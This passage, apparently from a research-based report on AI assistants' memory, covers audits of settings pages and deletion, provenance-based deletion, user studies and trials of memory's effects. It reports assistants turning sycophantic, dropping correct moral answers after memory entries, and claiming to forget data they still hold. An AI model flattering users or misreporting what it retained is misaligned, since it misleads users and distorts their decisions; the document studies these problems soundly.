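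Across the five products, the settings pages showed an average of 20.7% of the 83 details, and questions about specific details brought out 41.9%. The pages therefore showed about half of what the assistants could recall. The paper's summary says the pages revealed around 20% less, which makes the gap sound smaller than it is, because the difference is 21.2 percentage points, or about 18 details.

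That average covers very different products. Gemini had no summary page until November, so its result of zero is out of date. Copilot had a page for saved memories, but none of the 83 details appeared on it.

ChatGPT's gap of 26 details probably reflects its design at the time. Jarin and colleagues describe deleting a list of saved memories, which suggests that the test accounts still had the older system. In that system, ChatGPT could also use information that it had derived from past chats but did not show on the list. OpenAI concedes that the newer summary page also leaves things out, though the page might be more or less complete than the old list.

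Claude did best, with no gap between the two counts, but the match was not perfect. The page and both kinds of question together turned up 26 details, five of which appeared only in answers. Five is a small number, and one or two could be lucky guesses, but it matters for a company that promises users they can see exactly what Claude remembers.

Asking the assistant what it remembered was a poor substitute for checking the settings page. ChatGPT listed 26 details, fewer than its settings page did, and Claude listed only five. Users would have had to ask about each subject by name to find the rest. Nora would need to type "Do you remember whether I can eat gluten?", and she is unlikely to think of it unless she already suspects that the answer is wrong.

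The researchers also ran adversarial tests, which produced fewer correct answers on average than direct questions but revealed some details that direct questions had missed.

### How far the results can be trusted

Two days after the researchers had erased everything they could, ChatGPT still held the information that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis and had received approval for an American work visa. In Copilot, full deletion barely changed the share of correct answers.

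One innocent explanation is delay. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and when users turn off ChatGPT's use of past chats, it schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. A test after 48 hours could therefore find data that was due to be deleted. Gemini's results may be an example. The researchers could not find the option to delete its memories, so for the final test they could only repeat the steps for deleting chats. The share of correct answers still fell from 10.3% to zero, perhaps because the first deletion had needed longer to take effect. If so, some of what looked like hidden memory in the earlier test may have been left over from deleted chats.

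Delay would also matter legally, because the GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to respond to an erasure request. The audit does not prove that any company broke the law. But a company could stop using the information at once by marking it as unavailable, then remove it from its servers later. Under a functional deletion standard, an assistant that still gave the right answer about deleted information two days later would fail unless the rule allowed a longer grace period.

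The models may also have guessed some answers. A model is unlikely to guess a rare value such as ulcerative colitis, but some of the 83 details, such as gender and marital status, have only a few common answers. How often guessing succeeds depends heavily on the questions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that a model with no memory gave acceptable answers to 32.5% of questions about two fictional authors, but to only 1% of questions about facts from invented users' lives. The near-zero scores for Gemini and Claude after deletion suggest that the audit's details were also hard to guess, although some models guess more readily than others. The best check would be to ask the same questions from new accounts that had never received the details.

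The test could also have affected its own results. Each answer creates a new chat, and an assistant that uses past chats might draw on it later, so one successful recall could lead to several more. This could inflate the percentages, but it couldn't explain the first correct answer.

Two invented people are too few to rank the products reliably, especially when paid accounts may work differently. A different pair might have put Replika ahead of Claude. But two are enough to show that the visible profile can omit things and that deletion can fail, because one clear case is enough to show each.

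Grading by a model is the least serious problem. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer contained the right detail, and it agreed with human graders on 99% of 500 sample answers. A 1% error rate is too small to explain ChatGPT's 26.7%, but it could explain all of Claude's 0.6%, which is best treated as zero.

The audit's finding that settings pages were incomplete is solid for ChatGPT, where the company concedes it, and quite likely correct for Copilot. The exact percentages are much less certain. The audit also gives good evidence that ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika could still use some deleted information two days later, but not that they would keep it permanently.

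### Why one fact is hard to erase

Even a company that wanted to delete a fact immediately would have to find every copy of it, including paraphrases. Ohrimenko gives examples from three products. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up again in the next exchange. In Copilot, a user removed a fact from the list of saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but the fact was still in the chat history and soon reappeared. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its replies to those messages can remain and reveal the deleted information.

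The problem grows as an assistant builds on its own output. Suppose Nora asks the assistant to forget that she feels left out by her friends. Her original message and the memory entry made from it are easy to find. But the assistant also used that entry when it advised her to skip Tom's birthday. If a background process later read that advice and wrote "Prefers quiet evenings at home", this new entry would also derive from what she had said about her friends, but a search for "friends" or "loneliness" wouldn't find it.

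Searching by meaning rather than exact words helps, but it can miss information the user wants deleted and remove facts the user wants to keep. Ohrimenko tested a method that deleted every message sufficiently similar to the one the user wanted gone. With a fairly loose definition of "similar", the model could still answer 9% of the questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. A looser definition removed more of the unwanted information but reduced that accuracy to 25.8%.

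Ohrimenko's alternative is to record where everything came from. Her system, DeLLM, notes which earlier messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. To delete a message *m*, the system removes a set that she defines as follows:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} together with Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its context.

The definition refers to itself, so the system keeps following the links until it reaches replies that nothing else used. In Nora's case, it would go from her message to the entry, then to the advice about the birthday, and finally to "Prefers quiet evenings at home", and it would delete all four, whatever words they contained.

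With this approach, deleting the first message in a conversation would delete all the replies that followed, because chatbots normally base each reply on the whole conversation so far. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages for each answer, chosen for their relevance. On one test of recall, this lowered accuracy from 84% to 79% with one small OpenAI model, and from 76% to 69% with another. On a different test, with much longer histories, it improved accuracy, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to process.

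The deletion worked well. Ohrimenko gave the models facts about 100 invented people, asked them to forget one fact about each, and then asked questions about the facts they had been asked to forget. With ordinary memory, the two models still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions correctly. With DeLLM, both answered 2.5% correctly, close to a model with no memory, and they could still answer virtually every question about the other facts. In another test, with the fictional authors, the models using DeLLM still got 27.5% and 37.5% right after deletion, but Ohrimenko found that the answers were no longer in storage and the models were guessing.

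Background summaries, such as the one OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, are the hardest case because each depends on every conversation that went into it. If a user deletes one of those conversations, Ohrimenko suggests using the recorded links to rewrite the summary from the rest. Any reply that drew on the old summary would also depend on the deleted conversation, so a strict rule would delete that reply too. A single request could then remove months of unrelated advice. Ohrimenko accepts that some applications might need a looser rule, such as deleting only the replies that used the message directly. She also suggests showing users what will be deleted before they confirm.

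Even with a record of this kind, the system would miss some things a user might want forgotten. If Nora had also told the assistant, in a separate chat, that nobody from her old city ever calls, that message would not depend on the first one, and the system would keep it. Someone would have to decide whether her request to forget covered it. The experiments used small models and made-up data, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would face much larger costs. Still, the experiments suggest that much better deletion is technically possible if a company plans for it from the start. Adding it later would be harder, because a company can't reconstruct links it never recorded.

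### What a regulator could find out

Outside researchers can only question an assistant and infer from its answers what it has stored, but a regulator with access to the company's systems could look at the stored data. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the personal data and other information they need for an investigation.

In the most useful check, which would be fairly simple, a regulator would take a sample of consenting users and compare what the settings page shows, what the company stores about them, and what text the application adds to the model's context. Differences between the first two would show how much of the stored profile is hidden from users. The third would show how much of the hidden part matters, since an old note that never reaches the model is less urgent than one that shapes an answer every day. The regulator could also count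 how many hidden entries were inferences. The audit by Jarin and colleagues was not designed to do this, because its invented users had stated all their details outright.

The same access would resolve most of the doubts about deletion. If ChatGPT gave the right answer after a user had deleted everything, the company's records could show whether the detail came from a copy awaiting deletion, came from a store that the delete button doesn't reach, or was a guess. Repeating the test after two days, 30 days and 60 days would distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. If the company had used the chats for training, the regulator would also have to consider whether the model could have learned the detail, and stored records alone might not settle that.

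A regulator who inspected the database could see that it contained "Eats gluten" but not that the entry was false, because only Nora knows that. The data also wouldn't determine how much detail a settings page should show. A complete list might run to thousands of lines, many of them trivial or repetitive, and a user could miss a dangerous mistake in it as easily as if a summary had left it out.

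## Do people check and correct their profiles?

If Nora's assistant had a settings page listing everything it held about her, including the mistaken entry "Eats gluten", she would still have to open the page, spot the mistake and correct it. If few people do this, a right to inspect the profile will directly protect few people. It could help the rest indirectly, because researchers, journalists and regulators can act on what a minority of users find. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory only because 80 people had requested their data. But a law that relies on users to catch mistakes needs a good number of them to check their profiles.

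### Correcting the answer instead of the profile

In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 American adults with disabilities, most of them regular users of assistants. Seven welcomed not having to repeat details about their disability or their body, but only two described inspecting what the assistant had stored. One used developer tools. The other, who did research for clients, regularly asked each assistant what it knew, found the answer "90% right" and corrected the rest. The mistakes included jobs at organisations where the participant had never worked, because the assistant had mixed up the clients' details with the participant's own. Another participant had memory on but had never checked it, and one learned during the interview that assistants had memory.

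Even the careful participant probably missed a good deal, because assistants left out many details when Jarin and colleagues asked what they remembered.

Correcting an answer was more common than correcting the profile. Four participants corrected mistakes in the chat as they came up and moved on. This doesn't always work. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. The assistant then began ending its advice to drink water with a reminder that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the reminder.

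These accounts rely on what people remembered doing. The participants were also experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology, so ordinary users probably check less.

The best observational evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who watched 15 people use a prototype assistant with conventional memory controls. All 15 had at some point wanted an assistant to forget something. The researchers gave each person a fictional situation based on that experience and a prepared message to send, then asked them to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep the information. Only three found the memory page without help. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, two deleted the conversation, and the other three tried something else or took no clear action.

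With so few participants, the true share of people who would find the page could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly half. The prototype was also unfamiliar, so people might do better in an app they use every day. But the researchers had told participants there was something to deal with, and Nora would get no such hint about "Eats gluten".

Users can reasonably ask an assistant in the chat to forget something, but "forget this" could mean deleting a memory entry, deleting the conversation or just not mentioning the subject again. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of control as flexible but often ambiguous. The researchers inspected six chatbots using free and paid accounts, but did not observe any users. Xu and colleagues saw the ambiguity in practice when one participant asked the prototype to forget a phone number and then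 tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant did not believe the assistant. Another participant deleted both the memory entries and the conversation to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure that the information was gone.

The law could take more account of this habit. The GDPR does not require correction requests to take a particular form, so if Nora types "I can't eat gluten, please fix that", she has arguably made a request under Article 16. The company would then have to correct the stored entry as well as the next answer. It might object that it provides a settings page for corrections and can't treat every remark in a chat as a legal demand. But most people in the experiment never reached that page, and a company that advertises its assistant's ability to understand plain requests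 has a weak case for ignoring this one.

### No measured rate of checking

No published study seems to have measured how many ordinary users open a memory page or edit an entry in a given month. The companies could presumably count this easily, but they don't appear to publish the figures.

The closest evidence is self-reported and concerns other privacy controls. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 31.3% had ever deleted their chat history and 7.1% had opted out of having their chats used for training. On average, they had taken 1.4 of the eight protective steps the researchers listed.

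This is partly because some people didn't know about the controls. About half knew they could delete their chat history, and 28.9% knew they could opt out of training. But most of the 61 people who knew about the opt-out had not used it. (The paper reports three quarters, but its count of 41 is about two thirds.) Telling people about a control is therefore unlikely to be enough to get most of them to use it.

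These figures give only a rough idea of how people treat memory. Curiosity might lead more people to read a page about themselves than to look for a training switch, but correcting the page takes more work because the user has to judge each entry. Users may also have trouble with the settings themselves. Li and colleagues recount that Habib and colleagues found that people using older websites struggled to find the right settings page and understand its opt-out controls.

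A regulator could settle the question by requiring large providers to report how many users open the memory page, how many change something, and how many entries they correct or delete. The regulator would need only these totals, not anyone's profile. Researchers could also look through stored memory with users instead of relying on what they recall in interviews. For *MemoSync* (2026), a paper on AI coding tools, developers opened the conversation logs and stored memory from a recent project and went through them with the researcher. The same method would work with the memory page in ChatGPT or Claude.

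### What users think memory is

Many people have little reason to look for a memory page because they misunderstand what memory does. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users. A substantial group thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others saw it as part of the model's training data or as a process that actively works on information, and many admitted they didn't know. People who thought memory ended with the conversation would start a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction, but the new chat will have the same problem if memory carries the instruction over.

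That belief was correct for some products. Meta AI and Pi had no memory feature when Li and colleagues inspected them around the end of 2024. Users may have learned how one product worked and assumed that another product, or a later version of the same one, worked the same way.

People also misjudge what opting out of training and deleting chats do. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from their chats. Almost half thought that deleting their chats would do this immediately or within a few days. Someone who believes this might delete a conversation and see no need to check anything else.

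Other studies agree that users' understanding is patchy. Two 2025 papers by Jones and colleagues, *Users' Expectations and Practices with Agent Memory* and *From Storage to Interpretation*, examined how people understand and manage an assistant's memory. According to Xu and colleagues, users often only partly understand what an assistant remembers and how that affects its behaviour. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about memory and privacy, and Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied reactions to inferred information. Summarising these two studies together with Zhang's, Xu and colleagues report that users are often surprised by what an assistant has kept and become uncomfortable when a stored or inferred detail seems wrong or misrepresents them. So people care about errors once they see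 them, which suggests that low rates of checking come more from not knowing than from indifference.

### What users say they want

In interviews, people ask for more control than they seem to use. All five participants who discussed a visible record of the assistant's memory with Taheri and colleagues liked the idea. One called the ability to see and delete entries "a safety net, a safeguard". But the interviewer had proposed several of the designs, and it takes no effort to approve of a feature in conversation.

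The same participants were much less enthusiastic about controls that would need regular attention. Eight discussed a switch on each message to decide whether the assistant should remember it, and four rejected the idea. One said it was impossible to tell in advance when a fact would become relevant. Another said they would never use the switch because they had never really noticed when the assistant saved something. That participant used ChatGPT, which at least as late as January 2026 displayed "Updated saved memory" when it stored an entry, so users can evidently miss a notice even when it appears in the right place.

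Some participants wanted other controls. One was happy for the assistant to remember everything as long as nobody else could get into the account. Another suggested time limits for different categories and a button to erase everything. A third thought choosing what to share between sessions would probably be overwhelming, but still wanted to be able to make the assistant forget particular health symptoms.

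Xu and colleagues found similar wishes in a survey of 146 Americans who reported 179 occasions when they had wanted an assistant to forget something. Respondents wanted to know whether information had entered memory and to get confirmation that it was gone. Some had repeatedly deleted things or told the assistant to forget without knowing whether it worked. Others had done nothing because they saw no action that would help. The survey excluded anyone who had never wanted an assistant to forget, so it doesn't measure how common these wishes are among users in general.

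### Does seeing the profile increase trust or disclosure?

Companies might welcome a visible profile if it made people more comfortable with memory, and there is some evidence that it does. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos in which people judged a chatbot with hidden memory less favourably, and displaying the memory improved their opinion of it.

Xu and colleagues' own experiment also suggests this. The median trust rating rose from 3 with conventional controls to 4 with FENCE, their system for keeping chosen subjects out of memory, and ten of the 15 participants trusted FENCE more. But FENCE both displayed what was happening to each conversation and automatically kept sensitive conversations out of memory, so participants may have trusted it for the protection rather than the display. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving two groups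 the same memory system and showing only one group a full memory page.

The evidence on disclosure is thinner. One of Taheri's participants, a blind person aged 65 to 74 who shared little with assistants, said that seeing which data the company would save "might" make them more willing to use an assistant. This is one person's prediction about a feature they had not tried.

In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study, companion users reported telling their chatbots more over time and linked this to the companion's humanlike manner and its memory of earlier conversations. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed more like "a very intelligent box". Some people felt more in control of how the companion saw them, and some apps let users remove memories. But users mostly attributed their openness to being remembered, so these interviews provide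 little evidence on whether a settings page would also make users more open.

If a visible profile does make people more open, this helps them only if the page is accurate and reasonably complete. A tidy but incomplete page could lead Nora to confide more in an assistant without having seen everything it remembers about her. Regulators should therefore care more about what the page leaves out than about whether users find it reassuring.

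### Does a correction improve later answers?

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on corrections over time. The researchers built PAIR, a companion that helps people manage their emotions, and had 19 people use it for 14 days. PAIR stored recurring worries, users' corrections and the results of earlier advice for use in later sessions. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. They rated the guided conversations as more helpful over time, and the researchers link retained corrections to better personalisation in later sessions. When PAIR forgot a correction or repeated its advice, participants noticed that it was failing to adapt.

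This supports the common-sense view that corrections help if the system keeps them, but it does not establish how much. All 19 people used a version with memory, so part of the improvement could have come from getting used to PAIR or learning what to tell it. Participants were also asked to give feedback regularly, which few users of an ordinary assistant would do.

An assistant can store a user's correction and still fail to follow it when answering. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes cases in which the assistant identified a newer preference but the old one still influenced its answer. Suppose Nora's profile contained both "Eats gluten" and the later entry "Allergic to gluten". The assistant might acknowledge the allergy and still favour Italian restaurants. Her settings page would look right, so she would have no obvious reason to check it again.

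Deleting an old profile entry can remove information that the assistant needs. *HabitusMem* (2026) presents a system that keeps a preference the user has withdrawn and marks it as retracted. In one test, the record helped the assistant recognise the unwanted preference in three different wordings and avoid it each time. If the preference had been deleted, the assistant would have had nothing to compare those wordings with. This is a single worked case, so it does not show how often such a record would help.

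A record like this might suit Nora, but it would work badly for someone who had deleted "Looking for a divorce lawyer" and did not want a partner to find it. Correcting and forgetting need separate buttons, because someone who corrects an entry wants better answers and may accept a record of the change, while someone who asks the assistant to forget usually wants no record.

### Defaults and optional controls

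Since many people don't know about these controls or don't use them, most users will keep the default setting. This is a good argument against memory that is on by default and collects sensitive information, but it is also a problem for memory that is off by default. If memory had been off by default, the participant who learned about it during the interview would have gone without it and might never have known it was available. Taheri and colleagues warn designers who weaken memory to protect privacy to consider whom this would harm, since some disabled people depend on memory for access.

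Asking people directly may be better than either default. FENCE had already selected all 15 categories for protection when participants set it up. Xu and colleagues report that four people chose to protect all 15, which suggests that the other 11 participants turned at least one off. People who struggled to find a memory page were apparently willing to make choices on a screen in front of them. However, they were in a paid study, and many real users would tap through the same screen to get to the assistant.

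A prompt during the conversation can also work. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when someone was about to send sensitive information. The panel offered to remove or disguise the details and provided shortcuts to two of ChatGPT's own privacy controls. It made people more aware of privacy and encouraged them to protect themselves. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) studied a similar panel, but everyone used the version without it first, so any improvement in the second session could partly reflect practice. Neither study shows whether people would still read the panel after seeing it many times.

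Xu and colleagues argue for leaving sensitive information out of memory by default, because a user can add a missing fact later but can't easily undo an unwanted one. This is convincing for a confession about a friend or a bout of low self-esteem, but less so for Nora's allergy. By default, an assistant could save what a user expressly asks it to remember, ask before saving other health details, and leave out sensitive inferences unless the user has agreed to them. Most people could then get reasonable protection without opening the settings.

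The findings also affect how much credit a company should get for offering controls under the FTC's unfairness test or the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Only three of 15 people who had been told to deal with unwanted information found the memory page, so the page's existence is weak evidence that an ordinary user could have avoided the harm. A company could make a better case by showing how many of its users had opened the page and corrected something.

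## Does memory change what assistants say and what people do?

Few people seem to check their stored profiles, so an entry such as "Feels left out by friends" could stay in Nora's for years. The entry does harm only if it changes the assistant's answers, for instance by making the assistant more likely to advise her to skip Tom's birthday, and those answers then change what she does or how she feels. Rules on behavioural effects assume that both changes happen. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and they have much better evidence about the effects on answers than about the effects on people.

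Few studies compare an assistant with and without memory. Many instead test personalisation, by giving a model an invented description of a user, or sycophancy, by making a chatbot more flattering to some people than to others. These results are relevant to memory, but they can't show what would change if a company switched memory off.

### Advice with and without a memory profile

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. In an account published in May, the company mainly blamed changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

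Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy using real conversations. They asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and the students sent about 90 messages each. A model then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. To test for sycophancy, the researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had decided they did. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

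The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without any context, then the estimated change in percentage points when the model also had a student's full chats or memory profile:

| Model | No context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
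| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

The increase for Gemini would take sycophancy from under a third of its answers to about three quarters. In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. If information about the user were the cause, we would expect the chats to have the larger effect, because they contain more of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instructions may matter more, since the profile came with a prompt to personalise the answer. When they filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, sycophancy still rose by 5 to 15 points in three models. Some of the effect may therefore come from the length of the context alone.

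Kelley and Riedl (2026) found similar results in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly invented personas, with details such as age, job and personality, but no instructions on how to use them. On stories from the same Reddit forum, the models with a persona validated users' feelings more and hedged more, but were no more likely to accept the user's version of events or excuse the user. On general requests for personal advice, they challenged the user's framing more often.

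The two experiments differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the instructions caused the difference in results. But it suggests that a company's choice of prompt can matter a great deal. An assistant told to tailor every answer to the entry "Feels left out by friends" could treat Nora quite differently from one allowed to use the entry only when a question requires it, even though her settings page would look the same.

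Personas did weaken the models' independence in debates. When Kelley and Riedl asked the models to defend a position, those that knew something about their opponent were more open to the opponent's view. In a longer test of ten-round debates, the one model tested abandoned its position significantly more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. An assistant might therefore question Nora's account when she asks for advice, then give way once she starts arguing.

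Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopted users' political views when explaining government policies. Giving the model a student's chats made no significant difference overall, but its explanations came closer to the student's views when it could infer them. An accurate inference could therefore narrow what a user hears about politics, even though there is no error to correct.

### What memory keeps from an argument

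In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested whether memory might preserve a user's mistake and drop the assistant's correction. They started with 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality. For each one, they had two models simulate a short conversation in which a user insisted on a wrong answer and an assistant politely disagreed. They then asked a model the question in three ways: alone, after the full conversation, and with only the entries that a commercial memory system had saved from it.

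They measured how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the rates for the moral questions, with the full conversation and with three memory systems:

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
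| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The moral questions came from a dataset that had left out norms its contributors disputed, so the models were abandoning answers that most people would share. The effect was far smaller on the science and medical questions. The rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 1.5% to at most 4.3%, and the largest increase, in Qwen 3.5, was from 3.5% to 14.4%. Kelley and Riedl likewise found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions.

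Suppose Nora tells her assistant that it's fine to cancel on Tom without letting him know, and the assistant disagrees. The chat transcript contains both views, but a memory system might save only "Believes it is fine to cancel plans without notice". When she next asks about a similar situation, the model gets her opinion without the objection and may treat that opinion as a preference to respect.

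Bensal and colleagues found support for this explanation by changing how the simulated assistant and user behaved. With Mem0, which mostly saves what the user says, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, challenging the mistake reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. The rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9% when the user eventually conceded the point, but not when the user left the argument unresolved.

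Memory also helped when the user was right and the model was wrong. Short entries from the memory systems led GPT-5.2 to correct about 40% of its errors on science and medical questions, and entries from two of the systems led it to correct about 87% of its errors on moral questions. Giving it the full conversation instead corrected about 40% of the science errors and 72% of the moral ones. The moral figures rest on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 had answered the rest correctly. Bensal and colleagues conclude that memory corrects as readily as it corrupts, but that seems too generous, because the short entries did a lot of measurable harm and little measurable good compared with the full conversation.

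Much of the flattery that memory causes looks avoidable. Replacing Mem0's entries with a summary that recorded both sides cut GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions from 41% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%, but also slightly reduced recall. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over a long history.

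The content of an entry matters too. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, distinguishes entries that state strong beliefs, entries linked to the user's identity and entries that claim expertise. Models may repeat the belief, flatter the self-image or defer to the supposed expert. "Believes her friends take her for granted" carries much more of this risk than "Allergic to gluten", and a company could reasonably store it differently or not at all. The difference in content may also explain why GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the students' experiment while its close successor did so badly on the moral questions. The students' profiles contained assorted facts about their lives, whereas Bensal and colleagues' entries often stated an opinion on the subject of the question.

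Neither experiment used the memory built into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Jain and colleagues point out that companies don't offer these features through the programming interfaces researchers normally use, so they had to build a simple version. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested. The results show that memory can make answers considerably more sycophantic, but not how large the effect is in today's products.

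### Trials that switched memory on and off

Researchers have to assign memory at random to find out how it affects people, because users who keep it on may already be more trusting than users who turn it off. Two large trials have done this.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to chat with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. For half of them, the assistant received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them, while for the other half each conversation started afresh. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make the assistant more or less relationship-seeking, and varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

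People noticed the memory. Those who had it gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 when asked whether the assistant seemed to remember them, compared with 33 for those without it. Memory made no significant difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the assistant, or to their emotional and social health at the end of the month. It did lead them to see the assistant as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points out of 100, and to see AI in general as more conscious, by 4.5 points.

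The assistant's manner had much larger effects. A relationship-seeking assistant moved people 14.5 points towards seeing it as a friend, compared with one that avoided relationships. It also made them sadder when the week's conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, but did not improve their wellbeing. People found the relationship-seeking assistant 13 points more personalised even when it had no memory, so a warm manner can evidently make people feel known.

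In the other trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people completed five daily conversations with a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' chats, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. The preregistered main outcomes were closeness to the chatbot, over-reliance, disclosure, comfort with asking for advice, and regret. Memory had no significant effect on any of them. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, but just as much without memory as with it.

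The researchers also found some differences in analyses they had not planned as main tests. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster when the chatbot had memory, although these people didn't report more intimate conversations. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a task at the end. But by the end of the study they were less likely than the group without personalisation to consider it acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some are probably due to chance.

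On the first day, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Memory can't have caused this difference, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues note that it already had instructions to personalise, which may explain the result. This is another sign that prompts and memories have separate effects.

These trials are good evidence that memory doesn't quickly make ordinary users dependent or unhappy, but weaker evidence that it is harmless. Akbulut and colleagues designed theirs to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a smaller effect could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. An assistant can also build only a thin profile of a user in five days, or even a month. In both trials, the researchers paid people to chat on a schedule, so they couldn't find out whether memory makes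 people use an assistant more often or stay longer, which may be the most important question about dependence.

### Flattery without memory

The clearest evidence of effects on people comes from studies of sycophancy. According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119, Stanford researchers found that AI models validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. They also trusted the assistant more and were more eager to use it again, so companies have little incentive to fix the problem.

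*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant or had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't spend less time with other people.

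In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the assistant forgot everything after each conversation, but people with the sycophantic version still felt increasingly understood by it. Nora's assistant could therefore weaken her friendships without remembering anything about them, and a rule that only limited memory would not address this. Many users might not want a less sycophantic assistant, either. When the researchers let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

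Memory could plausibly make people less satisfied with their friends if it makes answers more sycophantic and sycophantic answers reduce that satisfaction, but no trial has tested the whole sequence. The sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial was designed to agree with people, while memory would change only some answers. If memory turned a third of answers from neutral to sycophantic, and the effect shrank in proportion, satisfaction would fall by about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. Neither of the trials that randomised memory could have reliably detected a change that small.

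People do act on an assistant's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The advice did not improve their wellbeing. These are self-reports, and some people may have been planning to do the same thing anyway, but the result makes it hard to dismiss bad advice as harmless on the grounds that people ignore it.

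Evidence on loneliness and dependence is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, Fang and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT by text or voice and assigned them different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chatted more. They also didn't compare ChatGPT with and without memory. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) didn't test memory separately either. It compared people who chatted with Replika with people who played word games. This can show the effect of a companion app as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of memory from that of the app's personality or the novelty of having someone to talk to.

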